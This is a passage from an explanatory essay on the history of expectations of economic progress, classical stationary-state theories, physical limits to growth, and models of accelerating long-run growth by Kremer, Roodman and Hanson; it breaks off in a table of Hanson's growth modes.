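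What the surviving texts omit is imperfect evidence of what people expected, because so much writing has been lost. Democritus wrote on nearly every subject, yet fewer than 300 fragments of his work survive, most no longer than a sentence. The writers were also mostly educated men with little reason to care whether peasants would become better off. Plato, for example, wanted to exclude craftsmen from political decisions, so his work is an unreliable guide to what craftsmen hoped for.

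Koselleck infers what peasants expected largely from how they lived, so his account only partly solves this problem. If peasants' living conditions are the main evidence for their beliefs, those conditions cannot also confirm that a lack of change caused the beliefs. The inference is plausible, but it needs some support from what peasants said or did.

People's behaviour may show what they expected of the future. Shaw (2019), in *Did the Romans Have a Future?*, looks at how Romans financed the state, planned strategy, made public gifts and lent money over long periods. Someone who makes a long loan must have some picture of the years ahead, even if they never write about progress. Shaw thinks that what the Romans did and failed to do points to a peculiar way of picturing the future. But this evidence is limited, because lenders and generals were not typical people.

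For most of the past 200,000 years, there is no direct evidence of what people expected of the future, because writing goes back only about 5,300 years, less than 3% of that period. Foragers 50,000 years ago may have expected the world to stay the same, but nobody knows.

### How belief in progress arose

Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher, gave an early argument for expecting more progress in the future than in the past. He reasoned that past errors were grounds for hope, because people who had made little progress with bad methods could expect to do better with good ones. As Koselleck notes, he also predicted that deliberate research would produce more and better inventions at shorter intervals. He forecast this acceleration around 1620, when productivity in England had probably only just begun to grow.

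The belief in progress grew partly out of religious hopes. The title page of Bacon's great work carried a prophecy from the Book of Daniel that many would travel and knowledge would increase, which the Bible places at the time of the end. Koselleck describes Europeans gradually moving the goal of perfection from the afterlife to this world, until by the eighteenth century it had become an endless task for human beings.

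J. B. Bury, whose *The Idea of Progress* (1920) framed the debate, did not think the Greeks had conceived of progress. He credited Francis Bacon with an important part of the idea, the view that knowledge should improve human life, but not with a full theory. That also required the belief that improvement would continue indefinitely and spread to people in general.

While hiding from the French revolutionary government in 1793 and 1794, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote a history of the human mind that ended with a forecast. He expected advances in knowledge to bring greater equality, more food and longer lives. He also expected the Revolution's ideals to spread, until tyrants, slaves and priests existed "only in history and on the stage". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this hope of freeing the masses separated him from Seneca, who predicted only that people would know more.

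By then German had its own word for the idea, *Fortschritt*, which Immanuel Kant may have coined. Koselleck notes that Kant rejected the old assumption that things would always stay the same. Kant conceded that experience alone could not prove that humanity would keep improving. He based his confidence partly on the moral view that the future ought to be better, which is a poor basis for a forecast.

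According to *Western society is shifting away from a culture of progress*, Joel Mokyr explains growth through culture and gives Bacon and Newton a leading role. If he is right, the belief in progress was partly self-fulfilling, because people who expected improvement were more likely to invent things.

*Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) reports a computer analysis of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. The language of science began to separate from the language of religion in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy used more language of progress during the Enlightenment, and works about industry did so from the eighteenth century onwards.

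An earlier draft by Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2023), based on 173,031 works, instead placed both the separation from religion and the rise of progress language in industrial works in the seventeenth century. The difference matters for Mokyr's theory. If English productivity began to grow around 1600, a seventeenth-century change could have helped growth almost from the start, but an eighteenth-century change could only have sustained it or sped it up. *Ideas, Progress, and Economic Growth*, Knowledge Problem's commentary on the draft, rightly calls the work useful evidence for Mokyr's hypotheses, but the later dates make it weaker evidence about how growth began. The evidence is also limited to the views of people who wrote or bought books, who were a minority of the English population.

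Most people probably began to expect rising living standards even later. Wrigley (2011) writes that once industrial growth could double output every half-century or less, each generation came to expect that it would be substantially better off than its parents. Doubling in 50 years requires growth of about 1.4% a year, which people can notice without keeping records.

### Economists who expected growth to stop

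Malthus wrote his 1798 essay partly to refute Condorcet, whom he named in its full title. Adam Smith before him and David Ricardo after him also doubted that growth could last. They expected it to end in a stationary state, where output and population stop rising.

They reasoned that the fixed supply of land would limit both the return on capital and the size of the population. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, calls the economies they described "organic" because nearly everything in them came from plants and animals. Even iron production needed land for trees, since smelters burned wood or charcoal. Raising more sheep or making more iron therefore left less land for grain.

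Ricardo showed how this would eventually stop growth. A simple example gives the idea:

1. A worker needs 10 sacks of grain a year to live. On the best land, one worker grows 20 sacks, which leaves 10 for the employer.
2. The population grows, and farmers start to plough poorer land where a worker grows only 14 sacks. The profit there is 4 sacks. Landlords with better land can now charge rent equal to its advantage, so profits fall to 4 sacks everywhere.
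3. Eventually the worst land in use yields only 10 sacks per worker. Profits are zero, nobody has a reason to invest, and growth stops.

An invention that raises every yield by a quarter restores profits, but only until people are farming land that used to yield 8 sacks and now yields 10. This is why, according to the HET Website, Ricardo thought the stationary state was inevitable, though trade and technical progress could postpone it. Smith also thought that a country could acquire its "full complement of riches" and then advance no further. In his view, wages could be high while the economy was growing quickly, but they would not stay high permanently.

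Historians disagree about how much these economists noticed of the industrialisation under way in England as they worked. Wrigley calls the Industrial Revolution largely imperceptible to contemporaries. He writes that the man in the street in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear that he was living through a more important one at home. By contrast, *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth* holds that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo could hardly help being impressed by the changes around them.

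The two views conflict less than they seem to. In his later chapter *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley accepts that all three knew England had advanced a great deal over the previous two centuries. They also understood the gains from specialisation and better transport, and Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the 1821 edition of his *Principles*. But they did not see that the limit itself had moved, and they still saw no reason to think that most people would be better off at the end of an expansion than at its beginning.

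The evidence on incomes gave them little reason to change their minds. Real wages were stagnant, and consumption per person grew so slowly that, by the calculation above, they would have needed about 40 years of good statistics to be confident of the trend. The Dutch had also grown rich and then stalled, as the theory predicted.

By the time Ricardo published his *Principles* in 1817, coal had largely freed England from the need to grow its fuel, although the country still needed land for food. Anyone could see the mines, but people needed a better theory to recognise that coal had relaxed the main limit on growth.

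In 1848, after the railways had arrived, John Stuart Mill still expected economic growth to end in a stationary state. Unlike most of his predecessors, he liked the idea. He hoped that people would stop struggling to get ahead of one another, share wealth more fairly and spend more time on the art of living. He wrote this only a few decades before incomes began to rise much faster.

### When experience is a bad guide

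The classical economists explained the past well. Every earlier boom had ended, in large part because the supply of land was fixed. But they were wrong to treat that limit as permanent. Wrigley therefore thinks the most important question about the Industrial Revolution is why growth did not stop, rather than how it started.

Their failure shows that a long and consistent record can mislead even very able people once its cause has changed, but not that people should generally distrust such records. At 25 years to a generation, some 200 generations lived between the invention of writing and the nineteenth century. A forecaster who told each of them that its grandchildren would live in much the same material conditions would have been roughly right some 200 times in a row, while one who predicted the imminent end of the world would have been wrong every time.

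This complicates the argument for expecting another transformation. The classical economists could have found out that they were wrong only by noticing that coal had replaced firewood, and a similar warning about today's growth has to identify something that is changing now. The mere fact that Malthus missed one break does not make another more likely in any particular century. (Modern forecasters have also made the opposite mistake and predicted breaks that never came.)

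Condorcet was closer to the truth than Malthus about living conditions. He expected people to live longer and grow more food, and suggested that they would choose to have fewer children before food ran out. He was much too hopeful that tyranny would end. In 1798, though, most of recorded history supported Malthus, while the evidence for Condorcet's view was little more than recent advances in science and the French Revolution, whose leaders had already turned against him.

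## How unusual the last two centuries are, and why their growth rate cannot last

Condorcet's hopes for longer lives and more food came true after 1800, and for many more people than were alive when he wrote. World population was about 1 billion in 1800 and has grown more than eightfold since, according to Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016). The average person became healthier and richer over the same period, although on Malthus's theory the extra people should have used up the gains.

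### Living conditions since 1800

| Measure (world) | Early figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | 43% (1800) | 4% (2021) |
| Life expectancy at birth | 32 years (1900) | 73 years (2023) |
| People over 15 who can read | about 10% (1820) | 87% |
| People in extreme poverty | nearly 80% (1820) | under 10% (2019) |
| GDP per person, in 2011 dollars | about $1,140 (1800) | over $15,000 (2018) |

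The GDP figures, from Maddison's estimates and their successors, imply growth of about 1.2% a year, which is about sixty times the rate between the year 1 and 1800.

In most of the world, life expectancy began to rise only a little more than a century ago. Our World in Data estimates that it was 32 years worldwide in 1900, within the range of 21 to 37 years that Gurven and Kaplan estimated for foragers.

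Of the five sets of figures, those for poverty are the least independent. The poverty line is $1.90 a day in 2011 prices, including the value of food that families grow for themselves. There were no worldwide household surveys before 1981, so for earlier years Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2023) relies on reconstructions of GDP per person and inequality. The fall from nearly 80% therefore partly reflects the same GDP data. The recent figure also depends on where the line is set. When the World Bank raised it from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, its count of the extremely poor rose by 125 million, although nobody had become poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025). Neither problem could produce a fall this large, and the figures for child deaths do not depend on GDP.

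### The price of light

GDP figures probably understate the break with earlier centuries, because price indices are poor at accounting for new goods. Statisticians can compare the price of candles, or of light bulbs, between two years. But when households switch from candles to bulbs, the usual method joins the two price series and misses the fall in the price of light.

The economist William Nordhaus avoided this by pricing light directly, in lumen-hours. An old 75-watt bulb gives roughly 1,000 lumen-hours in an hour. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) reproduces his series on the working time needed to buy light, which runs from 100,000 BCE to 1992. An ordinary worker needed around 40 hours to earn 1,000 lumen-hours in ancient Babylonia, about 5 hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. The working time needed fell by about 0.06% a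 year before 1800 and by more than 5% a year afterwards.

Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, calculates that conventional price indices understate the growth in the output of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or 3.6 to 3.9% a year over 190 years.

Light is an extreme case. It is a small part of most budgets, and haircuts and bread have changed far less. The correction for light therefore doesn't extend to the whole economy, but it does suggest that real incomes grew faster than the official figures indicate.

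### "This Can't Go On"

World output has grown by more than 2% a year since about 1800, up from under 0.1% for most of history, and it is natural to ask how long that can last. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, argues that even 2% is impossible to sustain for another 10,000 years:

1. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year. This is Karnofsky's guess at growth in the richest countries. The world as a whole has grown faster because poorer countries have been catching up.
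2. After 8,200 years, output has multiplied by 1.02<sup>8,200</sup>. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086, so this is 10<sup>70.5</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>.
3. A high estimate of the mass of our galaxy is 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> suns, each of about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kg. If all of it were hydrogen, the lightest atom, at 1.67 × 10<sup>−27</sup> kg each, the galaxy would contain about 5.4 × 10<sup>69</sup> atoms. The true number is lower.
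4. Nobody could leave the galaxy in the time available, since that would require travelling much faster than light.
5. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's.

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from the economist Robin Hanson. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the passage in which Hanson assumed that the whole world economy doubles every 15 years and calculated that it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> in 10,000 years. The choice of growth rate hardly matters, because halving it to 1% only doubles the time to about 16,500 years, which is still short compared with the 200,000 years our species has existed.

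Karnofsky sees three ways steady growth could end. In stagnation, growth fades until the economy reaches its maximum size. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy hits its limits, perhaps because some technology can copy human minds or do their work. An economy that doubled every year would hit those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. In a collapse, a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ruins the economy or kills everyone.

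He doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of these, because growth has accelerated over the long run. The next section examines the models behind this view. Whichever happens, he expects the twentieth and twenty-first centuries to be among the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because growth can continue at today's rate for only about 82 more centuries.

### Whether value needs matter

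An obvious objection is that economists measure value, which can grow without using more matter. A better song, for example, uses no more matter than a worse one. A reply to Hanson (Econlib, 2009) describes a universe containing only one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. If the experience were good enough, its value could be enormous even though the universe held no more matter than before.

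Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that an economy could grow to be worth several of today's world economies for every atom it uses. Suppose people valued some new experience at 10<sup>85</sup> dollars, or 10<sup>71</sup> times what the world now produces in a year. One person having that experience would be enough, since a human body has only 10<sup>28</sup> atoms. But someone who valued anything 10<sup>71</sup> times as much as their own life should gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10<sup>71</sup> chance of it.

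Karnofsky then supposes, more generously, that the best second of your life was worth a whole year of world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds, 2% growth would still reach the total in about 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this brings the date forward by only about 115 years. If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still.

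This makes steady growth for 10,000 years look very unlikely, although Karnofsky says he never meant it as a proof. The argument depends on his assumption that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value, and measured growth need not work that way. By Nordhaus's figures, an hour's work bought tens of thousands of times as much light in 1992 as in 1800, but the extra light did not make people's evenings tens of thousands of times better. An index that kept adding up such gains could in principle reach 10<sup>70</sup> without anyone being that much better off. But it would then be a very poor measure of how people lived, and a defender of endless growth presumably wants growth that keeps improving people's lives.

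### Energy and waste heat

Limits on energy come much sooner than the limit on atoms. In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy projects the world's energy use at a growth rate of 2.3% a year, which is close to the historical rate and means a tenfold increase each century. In just over 400 years, people would be using as much power as the Earth receives from the sun.

Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Murphy, a physicist, approximates the surface temperature *t* years after 2000 as

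T = [(F(1 − a) + p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>rt</sup>) / 4σ]<sup>1/4</sup> + 33

where *F* is incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), *a* is the share that the Earth reflects (0.293), *p*<sub>0</sub> is human energy use in 2000 (about 0.1 watts on the same scale), *r* is its growth rate and σ is a physical constant. The 33 degrees are a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. For the surface to reach the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, human energy use has to be about 20,000 times what it was in 2000. At 2.3% a year that takes about 430 years.

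The economy can grow without using more energy, though. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, start from an identity:

growth of energy use = growth of population + growth of income per person − growth of output per unit of energy

Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person grew by 1.73%, and energy efficiency improved by 1.2%, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If efficiency kept improving at that pace and population stayed constant, income per person could grow by 1.2% a year, about 70% of its recent rate, with no increase in energy use.

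Murphy doubts that efficiency can keep improving, and gives lighting as one example. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as the old bulbs and within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. At the historical pace, lighting would reach that maximum before the end of this century. The trend in Nordhaus's series therefore cannot continue, at least the part that comes from using less energy.

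Murphy also argues that growth in services cannot continue once the use of energy and materials stops growing. Suppose physical goods are half of the economy at that point, and total output keeps growing tenfold each century. Physical goods would fall to 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred, so food and energy would become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, since one person could then afford to buy them all and raise the price. In a reply on Noahpinion to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Noah Smith points out that air is essential, finite and free, yet nobody buys up the supply to raise its price.

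Air is a poor comparison for energy, because there is more air than anyone wants, whereas people would compete for a fixed supply of energy. But a necessity can take up a very small share of spending. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy is only about 2% of the value of output. If the share of physical goods in Murphy's example fell from 50% to 2% before levelling off, the economy would grow 25-fold during that fall, which would take about 140 years at his growth rate. So Murphy is probably right that there is a limit, but it could be far above today's incomes.

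### From a distant limit to this century

Smith's better objection is that a limit on growth 400 or 2,500 years away is no help in predicting the next hundred years. He accepts that growth must end eventually, but when economists speak of long-term growth, they mean a trend that lasts longer than a decade or two.

The same objection applies to Karnofsky with more force, because his limit is 8,200 years away. Some of his readers responded that he should call them in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that the long-run future matters more because far more people will live in it than are alive today, and that a view across billions of years makes it easier to see how strange the present is. These are reasons to care about the distant future and to keep an open mind, but not evidence that anything will happen soon. If we knew only that 2% growth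 must end within the next 82 centuries, and each century was equally likely, the chance that it ends in this one would be about 1.2%.

Growth could also end gradually. If the growth rate halved every thousand years, the economy would eventually level off at a few trillion times its present size, more than fifty orders of magnitude below the limit set by the number of atoms. Growth would slip from 2% to 1.87% over the next hundred years, a change nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. This future is consistent with everything in "This Can't Go On", and the next century would look like Business As Usual to the people living through it.

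Karnofsky accepts that growth might "fall gradually from here", so his calculation rules out only growth at a constant rate forever, which few people had predicted. It does not settle what will happen this century, so a forecast for 2100 still needs evidence about what is changing now.

### The slowdown since 1970

Some evidence on recent change points towards stagnation. The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because its great inventions could happen only once. Homes in American cities gained electric light, running water and telephones, and cars replaced horses. By Gordon's estimates, productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 and only about a third as fast afterwards.

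The essayist Freddie deBoer makes a similar claim. He says that the great changes in how people live came between about 1870 and 1970, and he calls what followed the "Long Boring". If he is right, the chart that Karnofsky reads as a runway has already started to level out for the richest countries. (DeBoer also has an argument from probability against expecting to live in an exceptional time, which a later section takes up.)

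Official figures for output per hour in American businesses are broadly consistent with Gordon's account. Output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, and by close to 2% a year over the next five years. The recent improvement is too short to show whether faster growth will last, because growth also picked up for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and then fell back.

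Statisticians surely miss much of the value of new goods, including free ones such as online maps and search engines, but they missed a great deal before 1970 too. Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the missed gains have grown, and Nordhaus's work gives some reason to doubt that they have. Electric light replaced gas and oil lamps during Gordon's special century, so correcting for it would raise measured growth in that century and make the slowdown larger.

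The Long Boring also describes the richest countries much better than it describes the world. The share of people in extreme poverty fell by about 30 percentage points in the 130 years to 1950, and by about 40 points in the next 70. More than a third of people were still in extreme poverty in 1990. Based on the growth rate that Abbot and Malani report, world income per person grew about 2.6-fold between 1965 and 2020. For a typical person in China or Indonesia, the decades since 1970 brought far more change than the century before.

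DeBoer could answer that these countries were mostly adopting inventions the rich world already had, and that such growth slows once they catch up. That seems largely right, and it is why Karnofsky bases his calculation on growth in the leading economies. The countries that have not yet caught up may not do so. Roser, writing for Our World in Data, expects the rapid fall in extreme poverty to end if current trends continue, because the poorest economies are not growing.

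### Harder ideas and fewer people

Gordon's history explains why one set of inventions ran out, but not why later ones should be any less important. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues offer a more general theory in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), where they argue that each further advance takes more research than the one before. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

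Abbot and Malani use a standard equation for the idea:

g = cL<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

- *g* is the growth rate of productivity.
- *L* is the number of workers, some of whom come up with new ideas.
- *A* is the level of productivity already reached.
- λ measures how much extra people help. At 1, twice as many people produce growth that is twice as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is above zero, past success slows further growth.
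- *c* is a constant.

With λ set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β range from 0.9 to 7.2 across different industries and data sets, with a median of 2.5. Productivity growth of 1% a year, about what Abbot and Malani find for 66 countries from 1965 to 2019, then has very different futures depending on the number of workers:

| Number of workers | Productivity growth after 100 years | Productivity after 100 years (today = 1) | In the very long run |
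|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a year | 0.51% | 1.95 | Growth settles at 0.4% a year |
| Stays constant | 0.29% | 1.65 | Growth keeps falling towards zero |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 0.14% | 1.46 | Productivity never passes 1.65 |

*Illustrative calculation with λ = 1, β = 2.5 and growth of 1% today*

The third case is close to a result that Jones published separately in 2022. If population shrinks forever, the total number of ideas people ever have is finite, so living standards level off while the population falls towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet". The result has practical relevance because the leading forecasts all show world population peaking within decades and then falling. Abbot and Malani point out that a shrinking population would also let income per person keep growing without more energy, but only if productivity keeps improving, which Jones doubts.

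Estimates of β are very uncertain. Bloom and colleagues could not estimate λ and β separately, so they had to assume a value for λ. If extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1 and the same data imply a smaller β. Abbot and Malani find that a β of 1.045 matches the steady growth of recent decades much better than 2.5 does. Even with the lower value, productivity growth would halve in a century if the number of workers stayed constant.

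In Abbot and Malani's projections, the date of the waste-heat limit depends heavily on β. If economic growth continues at its past rate, the limit arrives within 100 years when β is 2.5 and within 200 years when β is 1.1, but there is no limit when β is 0.9. They warn against reading these as predictions. The 100-year figure is particularly artificial because it assumes that people would make up for a shortage of ideas by using ever more energy. An economy that ran short of ideas would more likely grow more slowly.

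In all of these projections, people are the only source of ideas. Karnofsky's explosion outcome depends instead on a technology that greatly increases the number of minds doing research even as the number of people falls.

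## Whether the long-run record points to further acceleration

If people are the only source of ideas, a shrinking population means slower growth. For most of history the population was growing, so by the same reasoning progress should have sped up. The economist Michael Kremer turned this reasoning into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and tested it on a million years of population estimates.

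### More people, more ideas

Kremer combines the Malthusian mechanism with the assumption that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention takes the same effort to make whether ten people use it or ten million, and one person using an idea doesn't stop others from using it. A population twice as large should therefore improve everyone's technology twice as fast.

With α as the exponent on land, as before, the model works like this:

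1. A population *p* on a fixed amount of land produces *A*p<sup>1−α</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology. Output per person is therefore *A*/p<sup>α</sup>.
2. Population adjusts until output per person is back at its old level. If technology improves by 1%, the land can then support about 1/α percent more people. Kremer thinks a third is a generous estimate of α, which would mean 3% more people.
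3. Technology improves at the rate *gp*, where *g* measures how inventive each person is.
4. Population therefore grows at the rate (*g*/α)*p*.

The growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, so a population ten times as large grows ten times as fast in percentage terms. Economists call this superexponential growth. (In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same however large the quantity gets.)

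### The test on world population

Kremer compared the world's population with how fast it grew afterwards, in 37 periods from 1 million BC to the 1980s. The annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. By that rule, a population of 100 million doubles in about 1,300 years and a population of a billion in about 130. For the 3.7 billion people alive in 1970, the rule gives growth of 1.9% a year, almost exactly the actual rate over the next decade. Three other sets of population estimates gave between 0.50 and 0.82 points per billion.

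Most of Kremer's figures come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas, which Guinnane criticises as guesswork. Kremer argues that random errors would have weakened his finding that larger populations grow faster. If the atlas puts the population too low at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. He also looked for signs that McEvedy and Jones had a theory like his in mind, and found that they seemed to imagine population jumping after a great invention and then levelling off. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

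### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised sea levels and largely ended contact among the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island. If population drives technology, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when Europeans renewed contact after 1492.

Among five regions separated by the sea, the larger ones had more advanced technology. The Old World had the most advanced, followed by the Americas, with their farms, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

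Kremer also used the model to predict how densely people lived in each region by 1500:

| Region | Land (million km²) | Estimated people per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The order of the regions supports the model better than the numbers do. The prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of more than six. To match the Old World, Kremer also had to make the effect of population over six times as strong as in his test on world population. He suggests that the starting population may be too low and that the regions had land of different quality, which is plausible. But a larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could have given the Old World its lead even if having more people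 made no difference.

### Why Tasmanians lost some of their tools

Excavations show that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped. Slow invention can't explain this, because they lost something they already had.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. People learn a difficult craft by copying the best craftsman they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then someone does better, and the next generation copies that person instead. A large population has more of these lucky improvements. In Henrich's model, average skill changes in each generation by

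−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where *a* is how far a typical copy falls short, *b* is how much copies vary and *N* is the number of learners. Skill stays constant only if *N* is e<sup>a/b − 0.577</sup>. If *a* is eight times *b*, the craft needs about 1,700 people to survive, and if *a* is nine times *b*, about 4,500. Kremer cites estimates of 1,200 to 5,000 for Tasmania's population. On Henrich's account, people there could no longer learn from experts on the mainland, and the hardest skills gradually decayed.

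Archaeologists have raised several objections. Tasmanians may have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them, for example if they had used the tools to make warm clothing when the climate was colder. The claim that Tasmanians couldn't make fire, which Kremer repeats, rests on thin evidence from European visitors. Mark Collard and other archaeologists have found that the complexity of recent foragers' tools depends more on how risky their food supply is than on their population size. Kremer himself mentions that Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, so they gained some technology as well as losing some.

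Henrich's mechanism could well be real, but Tasmania is a poor test of it because nobody knows which tools people there still had a use for. The mechanism has limited relevance to world growth. Kremer thinks lost technology matters in a few isolated places but very little for the world as a whole.

### How much population explains

Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built a similar model and asked how much of the increase in new ideas came from having more people. In his simulation, people in the twentieth century produce about 110,000 times as many new ideas a year as people in 25,000 BC. He divides this into three factors:

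- The larger population multiplies the number of new ideas by 108.
- Earlier discoveries, which make new ones easier, multiply it by 4.
- Better rewards for inventors multiply it by 245.

Jones describes the last factor as an improvement in property rights, which lets inventors earn more from their discoveries. Without the improvement in the twentieth century, he calculates, the Industrial Revolution would have come over 300 years later. (He defines it as a large and sustained rise in living standards, so his date is later than the usual one.)

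The figure of 245 deserves some scepticism because Jones introduces changes in the rewards for invention to make his simulation match the population data exactly. Those changes can therefore include the effects of anything else that made people more inventive, such as printing or schools. His result is still a problem for anyone forecasting from population alone. If institutions mattered more than population size, growth sped up partly because of changes that the feedback between people and ideas doesn't explain.

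### Why the equation reaches infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation much like Kremer's to 2,000 years of population estimates. They announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the same idea to world product. His basic equation is

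dy/dt = s·y<sup>1+B</sup>

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. The growth rate is therefore s·y<sup>B</sup>. If *B* is 0, the economy grows at a steady rate. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, as in Kremer's model of population. For values in between, growth still speeds up, but less sharply.

If *B* is above zero, the economy becomes infinite at a definite date. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2<sup>B</sup>, so the next doubling takes less time. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting from growth of 3% a year, the first takes about 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

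The exact solution is

y = (y<sub>0</sub><sup>−B</sup> − sBt)<sup>−1/B</sup>

where *y*<sub>0</sub> is world product today. It becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero, which happens after

1 / (B × current growth rate)

years. With *B* at 0.55 and growth of 3%, that is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years. A smaller *B* only postpones the date. At 0.1 it would be 333 years away.

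### Roodman's dates

History is less smooth than this equation, so Roodman adds random shocks to represent events like plagues and lucky inventions. He fits the resulting model to estimates of world product from 10,000 BC to 2019 and gets a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median year in which the economy becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

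Roodman also ran the model forward from 10,000 BC many times. In one of these simulated histories the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. The real economy stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit. But for most of the period, he is in effect fitting his equation to estimates of population rather than output. He explains in his account for Open Philanthropy that the first figure in the series is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence.

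Sixty years from 2019 would be about 2080, over thirty years later than Roodman's median of 2047. The gap exists mainly because the economy has been growing more slowly than his fitted model implies. Ignoring the shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. World product had taken 19 years to double by then, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

Roodman tested for this kind of error by fitting the model to the data up to each date and comparing its forecast with the next observation. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts based on data up to 1700. Growth was also unexpectedly fast up to 1870 and up to 1913. Since 1990 it has been unexpectedly slow for four observations in a row. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and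 that his model can't fully account for an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman takes the result to mean that growth feeding on itself is unstable, but he doesn't expect infinite output. He also gives a theoretical argument for this instability. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If people in the models can also invest in technology, as they do in factories, steady growth almost never occurs.

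In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. A generation later, investment has doubled all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from two to six, so output grows ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold growth in the first generation.

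Growth can keep accelerating even if ideas become harder to find. With Roodman's illustrative numbers, the acceleration would continue unless every 1% improvement in technology made further research investment at least 9% less productive. He calculates from the work of Bloom and colleagues that the actual figure in the United States is about 3%.

But growth at the technological frontier has been steady. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman admits that no simple theory explains this. The steady growth might be a pause within a longer acceleration or the beginning of a slowdown, and his equation cannot show which.

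Output could also shoot upwards and then collapse, as it does in Roodman's simulation when he adds natural resources that the economy can use up.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two million years of estimated world product in a different way. He divides history into separate modes, each with its own steady growth rate. In the version he prefers, revised in 2000, there are three:

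| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from | Rise in world product due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | over 580-fold so far |

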